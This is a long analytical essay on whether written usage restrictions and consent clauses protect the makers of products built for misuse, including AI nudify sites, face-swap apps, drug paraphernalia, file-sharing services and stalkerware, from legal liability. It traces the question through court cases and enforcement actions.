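# Usage restrictions as liability shields for AI products built for misuse

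## What a usage restriction does, and when it is only nominal

A usage restriction is a provider's rule against certain uses of its product. Software companies have written such rules into their contracts for decades, and AI developers now do the same, forbidding uses such as harassment or making sexual images of real people. When a customer does harm anyway, the provider can answer that the customer broke the rules. This is often fair, since the maker of a general tool cannot supervise everyone who uses it. But some companies forbid abuse in their terms while their design, advertising or prices encourage it. Their restriction is nominal, meaning that they do little or nothing to make it effective, and the dispute is over whether it should still protect them from liability. Courts faced similar disputes long before generative AI, in cases about video recorders and file sharing.

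Briver LLC ran two "nudify" websites, which made realistic fake nudes from photos of clothed women. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024), Briver advertised one site with "See Anybody Nude for FREE", let visitors make a few images free, and then sold them credits. Briver purported to require the consent of the person in the photo, but the city alleged that it accepted any image and verified nothing. On many nudify sites, the consent requirement is only a checkbox that the user ticks to declare that the person depicted has agreed. Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis found no other meaningful guardrail in their December 2026 audit of the ten most popular sites, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026).

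San Francisco sued Briver despite its consent rule. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that Briver agreed to a permanent injunction against running any such site and to $100,000 in civil penalties. Because Briver agreed to these terms, no court had to decide whether the rule protected it from liability.

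### The forms of a restriction and their legal effect

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the rules of 30 developers of large general-purpose AI models. Fifteen put their restrictions in the terms of service, the contract that a customer accepts when opening an account. Ten had a separate acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that becomes binding because the contract or licence refers to it. The other five wrote the restrictions into the model's licence. Developers need such a licence for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because the people who download them may never open an account.

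For a hosted service, the contract lets the provider slow down or ban a customer who breaks the rules, and the customer has little ground for complaint. A licence is weaker. It allows people to copy and use the model on certain conditions, but it relies on copyright, and Klyman points out that it is unclear whether copyright covers trained models. The developer also has few ways of seeing what people do with a model on their own computers. A consent checkbox adds only the user's statement that someone else has consented, which lets the provider blame the user if the statement is false.

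Some providers also require an indemnity. Under Meta's Llama licences, the user must "indemnify and hold harmless Meta" against third-party claims arising from the user's use of the model. Klyman considers such clauses the clearest case of developers moving responsibility and liability onto users. But an indemnity doesn't stop third parties from suing Meta. It only settles whether Meta or the user pays afterwards, and it is worth very little if the user is anonymous and has no money.

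Whatever form a usage restriction takes, it binds only the people who agreed to it. The woman in the photo never agreed to the site's terms, so they cannot take away her right to sue. The state is not a party to them either. In a case brought by an outsider, the terms can serve only as evidence of what the provider wanted and foresaw.

### Secondary liability, deception and unfairness

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's wrong. Its reach varies by field of law. The US Supreme Court narrowed it for copyright in March 2026, when it ruled for the internet provider Cox against Sony's music company, which had sued Cox over its subscribers' piracy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the provider must have intended the infringement, and knowing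 that some customers will infringe is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Inducement means distributing a product with the aim, shown by words or acts, that people use it to infringe. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

According to Mondaq's *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox v Sony Means*, the Court counted Cox's contract terms in its favor as discouraging piracy, together with its warnings and suspensions. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* adds that Cox had closed accounts and that Sony had no evidence of Cox promoting infringement. The decision therefore supports a restriction that a company backs up with its conduct. It is much less clear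 how far it would help a company that had only the clause.

Authorities can also use consumer law, which covers deceptive and unfair practices. A misleading claim to customers, including a false claim about safety measures, is a deceptive practice. A company that claims to enforce its usage restrictions strictly but does not enforce them can therefore be worse off than if it had made no such claim. A practice can be unfair even without a false statement. Under the federal statute that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

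California, where San Francisco sued, has its own law against any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". The city argued that the nudify sites were unlawful because their operators had broken laws on intimate images or aided and abetted users in breaking them, and unfair because the sites offended public policy and did harm that greatly outweighed any benefit. Neither argument depends on what users had promised Briver.

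### Four uses of a restriction as a defence

Providers most often use a restriction to deny intent, arguing that they cannot have wanted a misuse they forbade. This argument is credible for a dual-use product, one with both lawful and harmful uses, because the rule is consistent with everything else the company does. It is less credible when the company also advertises the forbidden use, because a court then has to decide which of the company's two messages customers were meant to believe.

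A provider may also deny knowledge, arguing that it cannot tell who is in an uploaded photo or what she agreed to, and that it relied on the user's word. For a single image this is usually true. But a rule against undressing strangers is itself some evidence that the provider expected people to try. San Francisco went further and alleged that the operators knew that non-consensual images were the primary purpose of their sites.

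A developer can also argue that the user caused the harm by choosing the photo, uploading it and pressing the button. This defence is strongest for downloadable software and open-weight models, which run on the user's machine, where the developer no longer controls them. It is weaker for a hosted service, whose own servers make the image. The city accordingly alleged that the nudify operators created the images themselves as well as helping users to do so.

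Finally, a provider can say that it met the rules of a gatekeeper, a company that a product needs in order to reach or charge its users, such as an app store or a card network. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, give reason to discount such approval. They took 155 face-swap apps from the two big app stores and tried to put a clothed person's face onto a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images that varied by sex and skin tone. All four swaps worked on 68 of the 85 iPhone apps and 41 of the 70 Android apps. One possible reason for the gap is that Google required apps with generative AI to block forbidden content, while Apple had no specific rule for this. Approval shows at most that an app met the rules that the store had and checked.

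### The signs of a nominal restriction

The wording of a rule settles little, so the evidence has to come from the rest of the product. Advertising is the easiest part to interpret. A promise to show "anybody" nude conflicts with a rule that the person must first agree, and another defendant in the San Francisco case recommended his site as a substitute for "wasting time taking her out on dates". Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 nudify sites screen by screen and found that 19 specialised in undressing women. Ten sites required the subject's consent in their terms, and seven of those also mentioned it during the age check or before the user made an image.

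What a product does by default, when the user changes no settings, also matters. Briver's sites generated nude images from photos of clothed people. The city alleged that this worked on photos of girls under 18 because Briver had not installed available technology for detecting minors.

A company's price list can reveal more than its slogans because it shows what the company believes its customers will pay for. Nine of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied could place the subject in a sexual scene. Seven sold watermark removal in their top tier, and two sold deletion of the user's history. Eight ran affiliate schemes, and those that disclosed their rates paid promoters 25% to 50% of the revenue from the customers they brought in.

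A substantive restriction usually has safeguards behind it, meaning technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or correct misuse. To check consent, Gibson and colleagues suggest borrowing three measures from the sex industry: identity documents for the person depicted, human review of every upload, and a biometric match between the face in the image and the verified identity. They found none of these on any of the 20 sites. The drawback is that the company would hold very sensitive identity data, and they leave open whether anyone can build a check that is both robust and private. A filter that refuses nudity avoids this privacy problem.

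Enforcement records would be excellent evidence, but Klyman found that developers rarely publish how they enforce their policies. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that promote nudify apps, describes a leading app that gave itself the right in October 2025 to cancel rewards and remove credits from accounts. The study reports that promotion of the app on Reddit then fell sharply, and that most later mentions were complaints about lost credits. The timing does not prove that the new terms caused the drop, but the company could evidently enforce its terms when its own money was at stake. Only one of the 3,683 posts in the study's sample contained the word "consent".

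Replies from customer support show how staff treat the rule when a user asks for help breaking it. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), two file-sharing companies had helped users find and play copyrighted works, and the Supreme Court counted this against them. Changes a company makes after complaints also show how it treats the rule, if they are real changes. One operator in the San Francisco case moved its "Undress" feature to a new website in 2024 and assured customers that they would keep the "same functionality, prices, personal area, and features".

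### Why no single sign decides

Each of these signs is misleading on its own, the terms themselves most of all. Of the 38 face-swap apps whose terms required the consent of the people depicted, 27 (71%) allowed every nude swap that Daffalla and colleagues tried, compared with 70% of the apps without such a clause. The team could find no terms of service for 12 of the 30 apps that refused every test. A longer list of prohibitions does not indicate a stricter provider either. The open-weight developers in Klyman's sample prohibited more uses on average than the closed ones, and he suggests that this may be partly because developers lose little by banning a use when nobody can enforce the ban.

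Innocent advertising is also weak evidence that an app wasn't built for misuse. None of the app-store descriptions mentioned nudification, but one app hinted at it on an in-app tutorial screen, with text inviting users to put a face "wherever your imagination dares" and promising not to judge. A few others displayed warnings against explicit material but performed the swap anyway.

The absence of a filter is harder to interpret. Most face-swap apps had none, and it seems unlikely that 109 developers all wanted their customers to make fake nudes. Many may not have thought about adding a filter, or not wanted to pay for one. A company can also have a filter that works badly. Reface, the most popular app in the sample with over 100 million Android installs, blocked three of the test pairs but failed to block the one that showed a man with darker skin.

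Poor enforcement has the same ambiguity. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* counted 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on the freelance marketplace Fiverr, and 87.6% of them broke Fiverr's policies. This is a serious enforcement failure, but Fiverr mostly sells other things, and the count excludes any listings it had already removed.

### The signs applied to two products

Suppose a general photo editor's terms include the same sentence as Briver's, requiring the consent of anyone depicted. The editor advertises jokes with friends, sells sharper pictures to subscribers and refuses nude images, as 30 of the face-swap apps did. Briver advertised the forbidden use, produced it by default and charged for more of it. The complaint doesn't cover Briver's support staff or its record of bans. A careful investigator would want that evidence for both companies, and would also want to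 know what the editor's company did when somebody reported a way around the filter. Even without this evidence, the two cases are easy to distinguish, because Briver had nothing to enforce its rule, while the editor has a working block.

Without the filter, the editor is much harder to judge. Its advertising is still innocent and most of its uses are still lawful, so its maker would probably not be liable under a test like the one in the Cox case. Other laws apply different tests. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) read 63 US state laws on AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of identifiable people made or shared without their consent) and found only five that explicitly target technology companies. A Tennessee law covers tools "designed for the purpose" of creating the forbidden material, so it would not cover the unfiltered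 editor. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the provider of an image generator that someone has used to make a deepfake if the provider had no reasonable safeguards in place. The editor's maker could be liable there for the missing filter, whatever its terms required of users.

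## Video recorders, drug paraphernalia and file sharing, 1982–2005

American drug law used tests similar to Tennessee's, which asks whether a tool was "designed for the purpose", before Tennessee did. According to the US International Trade Commission, the trade in equipment for taking illegal drugs grew during the 1970s to an estimated 15,000 to 30,000 businesses. A shop could always claim that its pipes were for tobacco, so legislators wrote laws about how a product was built and sold. Shopkeepers then went to court over what those laws meant.

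### Goods "designed or marketed for use" with drugs

In 1978 the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, began requiring a licence from any business selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The licence cost $150, and sellers had to record buyers' names and addresses for the police. The Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery and smoking accessories, sued instead of applying, arguing that the wording was too vague for anyone to follow.

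Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected that argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). He wrote that "designed for use" refers to the manufacturer's design, not the shopkeeper's intent, and covers at least items that people mainly use with drugs because of their objective features. The phrase covers roach clips, which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette, but not ordinary pipes. The village police chief had never seen anyone use a roach clip for another purpose.

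"Marketed for use" concerns the retailer, who needs a licence if he deliberately displays his goods in a way that encourages illegal drug use. Flipside had put the magazine *High Times* and a guide to growing marijuana close to its pipes and coloured rolling papers. It had also posted a sign reading "You must be 18 or older to purchase any head supplies." Marshall cited this sign against the shop because "head" was slang for a frequent drug user, so the age rule also showed what kind of customer the shop expected.

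The ruling was narrow because Flipside had sued before the village enforced the ordinance. The Court only had to find that the ordinance clearly covered some of the shop's stock. Village officials had given confused testimony about which other items it covered, and the Court left that problem for later cases.

### What the seller must know

Lana Acty's company in Iowa, Posters 'N' Things, ran a shop called Forbidden Fruit. Officers searched the premises and Acty's home and found bongs, scales, chemicals for diluting drugs and advertisements for "Coke Kits". A jury convicted Acty and the company under a 1986 federal law on the mail-order sale of drug paraphernalia. The law defined paraphernalia as items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs, and Acty and the company argued that "primarily intended" referred to the seller's state of mind.

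In *Posters `N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about how to read the phrase "primarily intended or designed for use" in the federal drug paraphernalia law. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the Court that "primarily intended" refers to an item's likely use, judged objectively. The statute listed eight factors to consider, including the instructions supplied with the item, how the shop displayed it and whether the seller was a legitimate supplier of similar goods. Congress had based the list on a model law for the states but left out one of the model's factors, the owner's statements about the object's purpose.

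The prosecution still had to prove the seller knew that customers in general were likely to use the goods with drugs, but not that she knew what any particular customer would do. Blackmun refused to require proof that the seller wanted the illegal use. He reasoned that a seller's purpose is to sell, and that she is indifferent to what happens afterwards. If the law required proof of that desire, people could sell cocaine kits freely by showing that they did not care how anyone used them.

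Scales, razor blades and mirrors are harder cases because most people use them lawfully. Blackmun thought that the circumstances in which a shop displayed and sold its scales could make them paraphernalia, but that a box of paper clips would not become paraphernalia just because one customer said they would make good roach clips. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two colleagues, would have gone further and convicted anyone who sold an innocent item intending that the buyer use it for drugs. No justice thought that a seller could avoid liability by lacking that intention.

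### Why "for tobacco use only" did not settle the matter

Under these tests, a sign saying that a pipe is for tobacco makes little difference. It doesn't change the pipe's shape, and it changes the pipe's likely use only if customers obey it. It also doesn't show that the seller was unaware of the likely use.

State courts had reached similar conclusions before 1994. At The Choosey Beggar, a Kansas shop, many items carried stickers reading "Not intended for illegal use". The trial judge compared this to marking a firecracker "Not intended to explode". Kansas law required proof of the seller's intent, and in *State v. Dunn* (1983) the Supreme Court of Kansas treated the stickers as part of the evidence of guilty intent. A tobacconist had also testified that the pipes' bowls were so small that tobacco would burn in them for a minute at most. The trial judge found that 16 of the 22 exhibits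 were paraphernalia and excluded others, such as rolling papers and a cigarette case.

A mail-order business in Illinois printed disclaimers in its catalogues saying its products were only for use with tobacco and legal herbs. In *People v. Ziegler* (1986), the Illinois Appellate Court found the disclaimers unpersuasive and took them as a sign that the sellers knew they were selling drug paraphernalia. None of the pipes was made of a traditional material such as briar or clay, and some products had names taken from drug slang.

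The owner of the Fatty Shack in Virginia Beach posted rules telling customers that they would have to leave if they used words such as "bong" or "weed", and he told a state trooper that he would not sell to anyone who called his water pipes bongs. But he sold few if any tobacco products, and he admitted that he had never smoked tobacco with any of the items. In *Brian Lee Morrison v Commonwealth of Virginia* (2002), the Court of Appeals of Virginia applied the knowledge test from the Posters case and counted the rules as further proof that he knew of the illegal uses. Even if he enforced them, the rules restricted only what customers said, not how they used the pipes.

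Being a real tobacconist protects a seller better than posting a sign saying its goods are for tobacco. Federal law exempts items "traditionally intended for use with tobacco products". *Drug Paraphernalia* (Bybee and DeFranco, 1991), a Justice Department manual for prosecutors, cites a ruling that a pipe does not qualify merely because someone could smoke tobacco in it.

Critics have thought this approach too loose. Jacob Sullum argues in *Tainted by drugs* that the objective test depends in practice on the judgment of a prosecutor who does not believe the tobacco sign. The magazine Reason objects that police and prosecutors rely on opinions about drugs, so a pipe is more likely to count as illegal beside a "Legalize It" T-shirt. This objection is serious because a shopkeeper can favour legalisation and still sell tobacco pipes. The comedian Tommy Chong was arrested in 2003 over a website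 that sold bongs, although every page limited the products to tobacco and legal blends, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *For Tobacco Use Only*. He pleaded guilty, so no court had to weigh the disclaimer.

Prosecutors could also lose. An appeals court reversed a conviction involving an Ohio shop, The Shed, according to a news report reposted by CannabisNews. An employee had testified that all staff signed rules against selling products for drug use. The court noted that the prosecutor had called only two witnesses, both police officers, and that "common sense" was not enough to establish guilt.

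### The video recorder and its lawful uses

Copyright law was much more lenient toward sellers. Universal and Disney sued Sony over its Betamax home video recorder, arguing that Sony was responsible when customers copied the studios' broadcasts. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four, in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Justice John Paul Stevens borrowed patent law's rule that selling a staple article of commerce, meaning a product with ordinary lawful uses, does not make the seller a party to buyers' infringements.

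Under this rule a product need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Betamax met this standard because of time-shifting, or recording a show to watch it later. Some copyright holders, including sports leagues, were happy for viewers to do this, and the Court ruled that even unauthorised time-shifting at home was fair use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, takes the rule to protect a technology's lawful uses even if most of its users infringe.

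Sony knew that customers in general might copy protected shows. Similar general knowledge was enough to convict Acty, but the products were very different. Blackmun could think of only contrived lawful uses for a bong, such as a flower vase, while banning the Betamax would have taken a useful machine away from people who were doing nothing wrong. Sony also had no dealings with most buyers after the sale, whereas online services would have far more contact with their users.

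### Napster and Aimster

Napster's users copied music directly from one another's computers, but they found it through an index on Napster's servers. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit followed the Sony case and refused to infer from the system's design alone that Napster knew of the infringement. But it held that a service knowingly contributes to infringement if it learns of specific infringing files and leaves them available. The record industry had told Napster about more than 12,000 such files. A co-founder had also written that Napster needed to remain ignorant of users' real names because they were "exchanging pirated music".

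Aimster offered encrypted file sharing and argued that it could not know what its users were copying. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003). He wrote that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge in copyright law, and that a company cannot gain immunity by using encryption to avoid learning what it strongly suspects. Aimster had good reason to suspect infringement, because the only examples of file sharing in its tutorial involved copyrighted music, and its club let members download the most popular songs with one click for $4.95 a month.

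Posner could imagine several lawful uses for the service, but Aimster had produced no evidence that anyone had ever used it lawfully. He added that if infringing uses are substantial, the provider must show that eliminating or greatly reducing them would have been disproportionately expensive. This test is stricter than the one in the Sony case and comes close to requiring reasonable safeguards, as Arkansas now does for image generators.

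### Grokster and the evidence of intent

Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software that did not depend on a central index like Napster's. The Ninth Circuit ruled for them. According to *Nice Questions Unanswered*, a review of the litigation, the court read the Sony case as protecting any product with commercially significant lawful uses unless the distributor had specific knowledge of infringement. The two companies could hardly have such knowledge in time to act on it, because the files never passed through their computers.

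The film studios commissioned a statistician, who estimated that nearly 90% of the files available on the network used by Grokster were copyrighted works. The file-sharing companies disputed the method and pointed out that some copyright holders allow free copying, but they conceded that most downloads infringed copyright.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a unanimous Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit without deciding whether the remaining lawful use was substantial. Justice David Souter wrote that the Sony case limits when courts may infer intent from a product's design but does not require them to ignore direct evidence of intent. Copyright law's inducement test comes from this opinion and requires "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement". Knowledge of infringement alone is not enough, as in the later Cox case, and neither are ordinary services such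 as technical support.

Souter relied most on the companies' pursuit of former Napster users. Customers who had come to Napster for free copies of popular songs were unlikely to want anything else from its successor. StreamCast had prepared advertisements calling its program the leading alternative to Napster and asking what people would do if the courts shut Napster down. Souter treated these as evidence of StreamCast's intent, whether or not they ever reached the public. Grokster had put hidden codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it.

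Neither company had tried to develop a filter or any other way of reducing infringement. The Ninth Circuit had considered this irrelevant because the companies had no separate duty to monitor users. Souter thought it reinforced the other evidence of intent, but he added in footnote 12 that, without such other evidence, a court cannot hold a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product is capable of substantial lawful uses.

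The companies also showed advertisements to people using their software, so they earned more when people used it more, and most of that use was infringing. Souter said this would not prove unlawful intent by itself either, since almost any company supported by advertising wants more use. The missing filters and the business model mattered because the companies had already shown whom they were trying to attract.

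The case went back to the lower courts. Grokster settled and shut down in November 2005, and a trial judge found StreamCast liable the following year.

### The fear for general tools

The justices disagreed about how much protection the Sony rule should still give. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by two colleagues, thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak for the companies to win without a trial. She gave little weight to a large number of lawful files if infringing files vastly outnumbered them. Justice Stephen Breyer, also joined by two colleagues, replied that by the studios' own figures about 10% of the files were apparently lawful, compared with about 9% of recordings that copyright holders had authorised in the Sony case. He also expected lawful uses to grow.

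Breyer's larger concern was for inventors. He argued that the Sony rule had protected the makers of photocopiers, search engines and music players because they could tell in advance that they were safe from liability. If they had to prove how much lawful use a new product would attract, a wrong guess could cost them up to $30,000 in statutory damages for each work infringed. Breyer opposed weakening the Sony rule, but he joined Souter's opinion and accepted that companies could be liable for infringement they actively encouraged.

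Technology groups also worried about the intent test. On the day of the decision, Fred von Lohmann of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had helped to defend StreamCast, predicted more lawsuits and legal uncertainty. He expected companies to change their products to please Hollywood rather than pay to defend them. An intent test gives plaintiffs a reason to search years of internal email for an incriminating remark, and even a company that wins still has to pay its lawyers.

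Sony's advertisements, which had urged people to "record favorite shows" and "build a library", show how uncertain the test can be. Souter said that neither use was necessarily infringing. But the 1984 decision had approved only recording a show to watch it later, and a less sympathetic judge might have read "build a library" as an invitation to infringe. Under footnote 12, makers of general tools need not add a filter merely to avoid copyright liability, but they can still face disputes over their slogans.

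### What a written prohibition was worth

A prohibition on misuse did not protect a seller under the "designed for use" test, which depended only on the object. It could even help the prosecution under the knowledge test in the Posters case, as it did against the Virginia shopkeeper. Sony's operating instructions contained a copyright warning, though the dissenters noted that its advertising did not. Stevens based his decision on the recorder's lawful uses, so Sony would presumably have won without the warning.

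Napster's terms of use hurt its defense. The company was accused both of knowingly contributing to infringement and of vicarious liability, which applies to a business that profits from infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. Napster's website reserved the right to close the accounts of users who broke the law, and the Ninth Circuit treated that clause as evidence of control. To escape liability, Napster had to use that right as fully as its system allowed. Grokster had reserved a similar right, but its software required no registration or login, and the Ninth Circuit concluded that it could not effectively block users. For a time, then, a company could reduce its legal risk by building a product whose rules it could not enforce.

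The file-sharing service Aimster had a policy of terminating repeat infringers, which federal law requires of online services that want protection from copyright damages. But its encryption kept it from identifying them, and the trial judge held that Aimster had not implemented the policy because it had made enforcement impossible.

A sincere prohibition on misuse could help a defendant most under the inducement test, where the plaintiff must prove an unlawful aim. But neither Grokster nor StreamCast had the kind of enforcement record that later helped Cox. Grokster emailed warnings to users after copyright holders complained but never blocked anyone, and StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of firms it thought were monitoring infringement.

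## Spyware sold for lawful monitoring, 2008–2026

Like the file-sharing services, companies that sell monitoring software face the question of whether a rule against misuse matters when the product makes misuse easy. Stalkerware is software that secretly monitors another person's phone or computer, and its sellers have often described it as a tool for watching children and employees. A parent may have good reason to read a young child's messages, and an employer may want to know what staff do on company computers, but software that copies messages without showing an icon works just as well on a husband or wife.

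A seller that requires the monitored person's consent has little reason to hide the app, because anyone who has consented already knows about it. Hiding it makes more sense when the monitored person is a child. A teenager who notices the app may delete it, and several US courts let a parent consent on a child's behalf. A seller can therefore defend a hidden app as a product for parents, whoever buys it.

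### A crime defined by design

Section 2512 of the federal criminal code, *Manufacture, distribution, possession, and advertising of wire, oral, or electronic communication intercepting devices*, is a US wiretap provision much older than the smartphone. It prohibits shipping a device across state lines if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. Violating it is a crime.

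The provision also bans advertisements that promote using any device for secret interception, according to the US Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, an archived guide for prosecutors. An ordinary voice recorder is legal to sell, but a shop breaks the law if its advertising urges husbands to hide one under the bed.

This test resembles the one for drug paraphernalia, and a clause requiring consent helps a spyware seller about as little as a "tobacco only" sign helped a pipe shop. Labeling an app as a parental tool also protects the seller less than it appears to, because the provision refers to secret interception and doesn't mention the buyer's motives. Read literally, it could cover an app for secretly reading a child's messages. An app that always shows the child a notice carries much less legal risk for its maker. An app that tracks only a phone's location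 is also much safer, because the provision concerns communications.

### RemoteSpy and StealthGenie

The first major case relied on consumer law instead. CyberSpy Software, a Florida company, sold RemoteSpy, a program that recorded everything typed on a computer. According to the FTC, CyberSpy gave customers detailed instructions for disguising the program as a harmless file, such as a photo attached to an email. When the victim clicked on the file, RemoteSpy installed itself silently. eWeek's *FTC Wins Victory in Keylogger Case* reports that the program also captured passwords and screenshots, and that customers viewed the collected data on a website CyberSpy ran.

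A court temporarily halted sales of RemoteSpy in 2008, and the case ended with the FTC's *Stipulated Final Order for Permanent Injunction* (2010), a settlement in which CyberSpy admitted no violation. Help Net Security's *The termination of a spyware business* reports that CyberSpy could no longer advertise that RemoteSpy could be disguised and installed without the owner's knowledge. The software had to disclose its presence on the computer and get the owner's consent before installation. CyberSpy also had to warn customers that improper use might be illegal, and to remove old versions from computers where customers had installed them.

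The warning alone would have achieved little, because only the person doing the spying would have seen it. The consent step was more important because it appeared on the monitored computer, where the victim had some chance of seeing it. But a man who owned the family computer could still consent as its owner and then read his wife's messages.

Prosecutors brought criminal charges over StealthGenie, an app that intercepted calls and messages on phones. The US Department of Justice's *Pakistani Man Indicted Selling StealthGenie Spyware App* named Hammad Akbar as chief executive of the company that advertised and sold it. ABA Journal's *Maker of eavesdropping and surveillance app indicted* reported that StealthGenie cost $100 to $200 a year and that, according to the indictment, more than 65% of its users had probably bought it to watch romantic partners. If that figure was right, Akbar would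 have struggled to present StealthGenie as a product for parents.

SecurityWeek's *Man Pleads Guilty to Selling StealthGenie Spyware* reports that the seller of the StealthGenie app pleaded guilty in 2014 and was fined $500,000. He also had to give the app's source code to the government, according to the broadcaster VOA, which described the case as the first criminal conviction for advertising and selling a spyware app for mobile devices. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide how many customers must be parents before an undetectable app counts as a legitimate product.

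### When the seller keeps the messages

Javier Luis, in Florida, became friends online with Catherine Zang, in Ohio. Her suspicious husband secretly installed a program called WebWatcher on the computer she used, and it captured Luis's messages as well as hers. Luis, representing himself, sued the program's maker, Awareness Technologies. He had not bought WebWatcher or accepted its terms, and the computer was not his.

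In *Luis v. Zang*, a divided Sixth Circuit held that Luis's suit against Awareness, which sold the WebWatcher spyware, could go ahead (Gilman, 2016). The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Cloud Storage Trips Up Spyware Software Service Under the Wiretap Act* attributes the result to how WebWatcher worked. Luis alleged that the software copied messages to Awareness's servers in "near real-time", and that the company's marketing encouraged illegal use. If those allegations were true, Awareness could be liable for storing the intercepted messages, but not merely for selling the software.

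This reasoning makes it much harder for a seller that stores the messages to blame its customers. Many spyware sellers store them because customers want to read them on their own phones.

The decision established only that Luis would have a claim if his allegations were true, and one of the three judges dissented. The full court refused to rehear the case a month later, according to a copy of the Sixth Circuit's *Luis v. Zang* (2016). Inside Privacy's *Sixth Circuit Allows Lawsuit to Proceed Against Electronic Monitoring Software Company* suggested that the ruling might be an outlier, but also that it showed future plaintiffs how to bring similar claims.

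### Retina-X, SpyFone and the New York settlement

Retina-X Studios sold three phone-monitoring apps, MobileSpy, PhoneSheriff and TeenShield. The company stated in its legal policies that the apps were for monitoring employees and children. The FTC alleged that Retina-X did nothing to ensure that customers used them that way, and that the apps could run without the phone user's knowledge or permission. To install the apps, buyers had to bypass the phone manufacturer's restrictions, which made the phone less secure. Few employers would want to do this to company phones, so the installation procedure was evidence against the stated purpose.

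Under the 2019 settlement, Retina-X could sell monitoring apps again only if buyers stated that they would monitor no one but a child, an employee or an adult who had agreed in writing. The app would also have to display an icon with its name, which only a parent could remove, and only from a child's phone. The FTC was willing to accept a buyer's declaration as one part of a working restriction. Most of the protection would come from the icon, which would alert an adult if the buyer had lied.

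The FTC treated SpyFone more harshly two years later. SpyFone too had marketed its apps for monitoring children or employees. The FTC alleged that the apps let buyers watch people secretly and required buyers to disable security protections on the phone. SpyFone was also careless in storing the data it collected. A hacker broke into its server in 2018 and obtained the data of about 2,200 consumers, according to Law Street Media's *In Final Order, FTC Bans "Stalkerware" Provider SpyFone from Spyware Business*.

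Under the 2021 order, the company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, may not offer or advertise any surveillance app, service or business. They also had to delete the data they had collected illegally and tell phone owners that someone might have monitored them. Zuckerman asked the FTC on 27 June 2025 to lift or modify the order. The agency refused that December because he had not shown that the facts or the law had changed enough. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejects Spyware Company Owner's Attempt to Overturn Ban* (2025) reports that the agency also cited his failure to comply with the original order, including alleged failures to protect sensitive data in 2023.

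New York's attorney general took an approach closer to that of the Retina-X settlement. In February 2023, Patrick Hinchy and 16 companies he controlled, which had promoted apps such as Highster Mobile and PhoneSpector, agreed to pay $410,000 and to change the apps to notify a phone's owner of the monitoring. Among other things, the state accused them of making misleading claims about refunds and data security, which harmed the buyers rather than the people they spied on.

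All three settlements rest on consumer law. Its unfairness test fits stalkerware well because people cannot reasonably avoid an app they cannot see. However, a settlement is weak evidence of what a court would decide. The FTC also alleged that SpyFone had poor security, which might have supported a case even if every customer had been a parent monitoring their own child.

### What sellers told their customers

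For *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues searched the web and app stores with phrases an abusive partner might type, followed related searches and used machine learning to sort the results. They found several hundred apps an abuser could use. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were dual-use products, such as apps for protecting children or finding a lost phone.

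The researchers also contacted customer support, posing as women who wanted to secretly track their husbands. Of the nine companies that replied, only TeenSafe refused to help. The sample is small, and a support agent's answer may not reflect company policy. Still, a consent rule should prevent exactly this use, so a company that took its rule seriously would have told its staff how to answer.

Federal agents ran a similar test on pcTattletale. The company sold what it called "employee and child-monitoring" software, according to Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026). Agents posed as affiliate marketers, who advertise a product for a commission, and approached the company's founder, Bryan Fleming. TechNadu's *Founder of pcTattletale Spyware App Pleads Guilty in Federal Stalkerware Case* reports that they obtained evidence that he pitched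 the software as a way to "catch a cheater". Fleming explained his intentions to people he thought would help him sell the app, so the agents did not have to infer them from its design.

heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* dates the offence to 2017–2022 and Fleming's arrest to December 2022. The business collapsed in 2024 after a data breach exposed more than 138,000 users, and Fleming did not plead guilty until January 2026. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* describes the charge in terms that match section 2512, including that he knew people would use the product mainly for secret interception.

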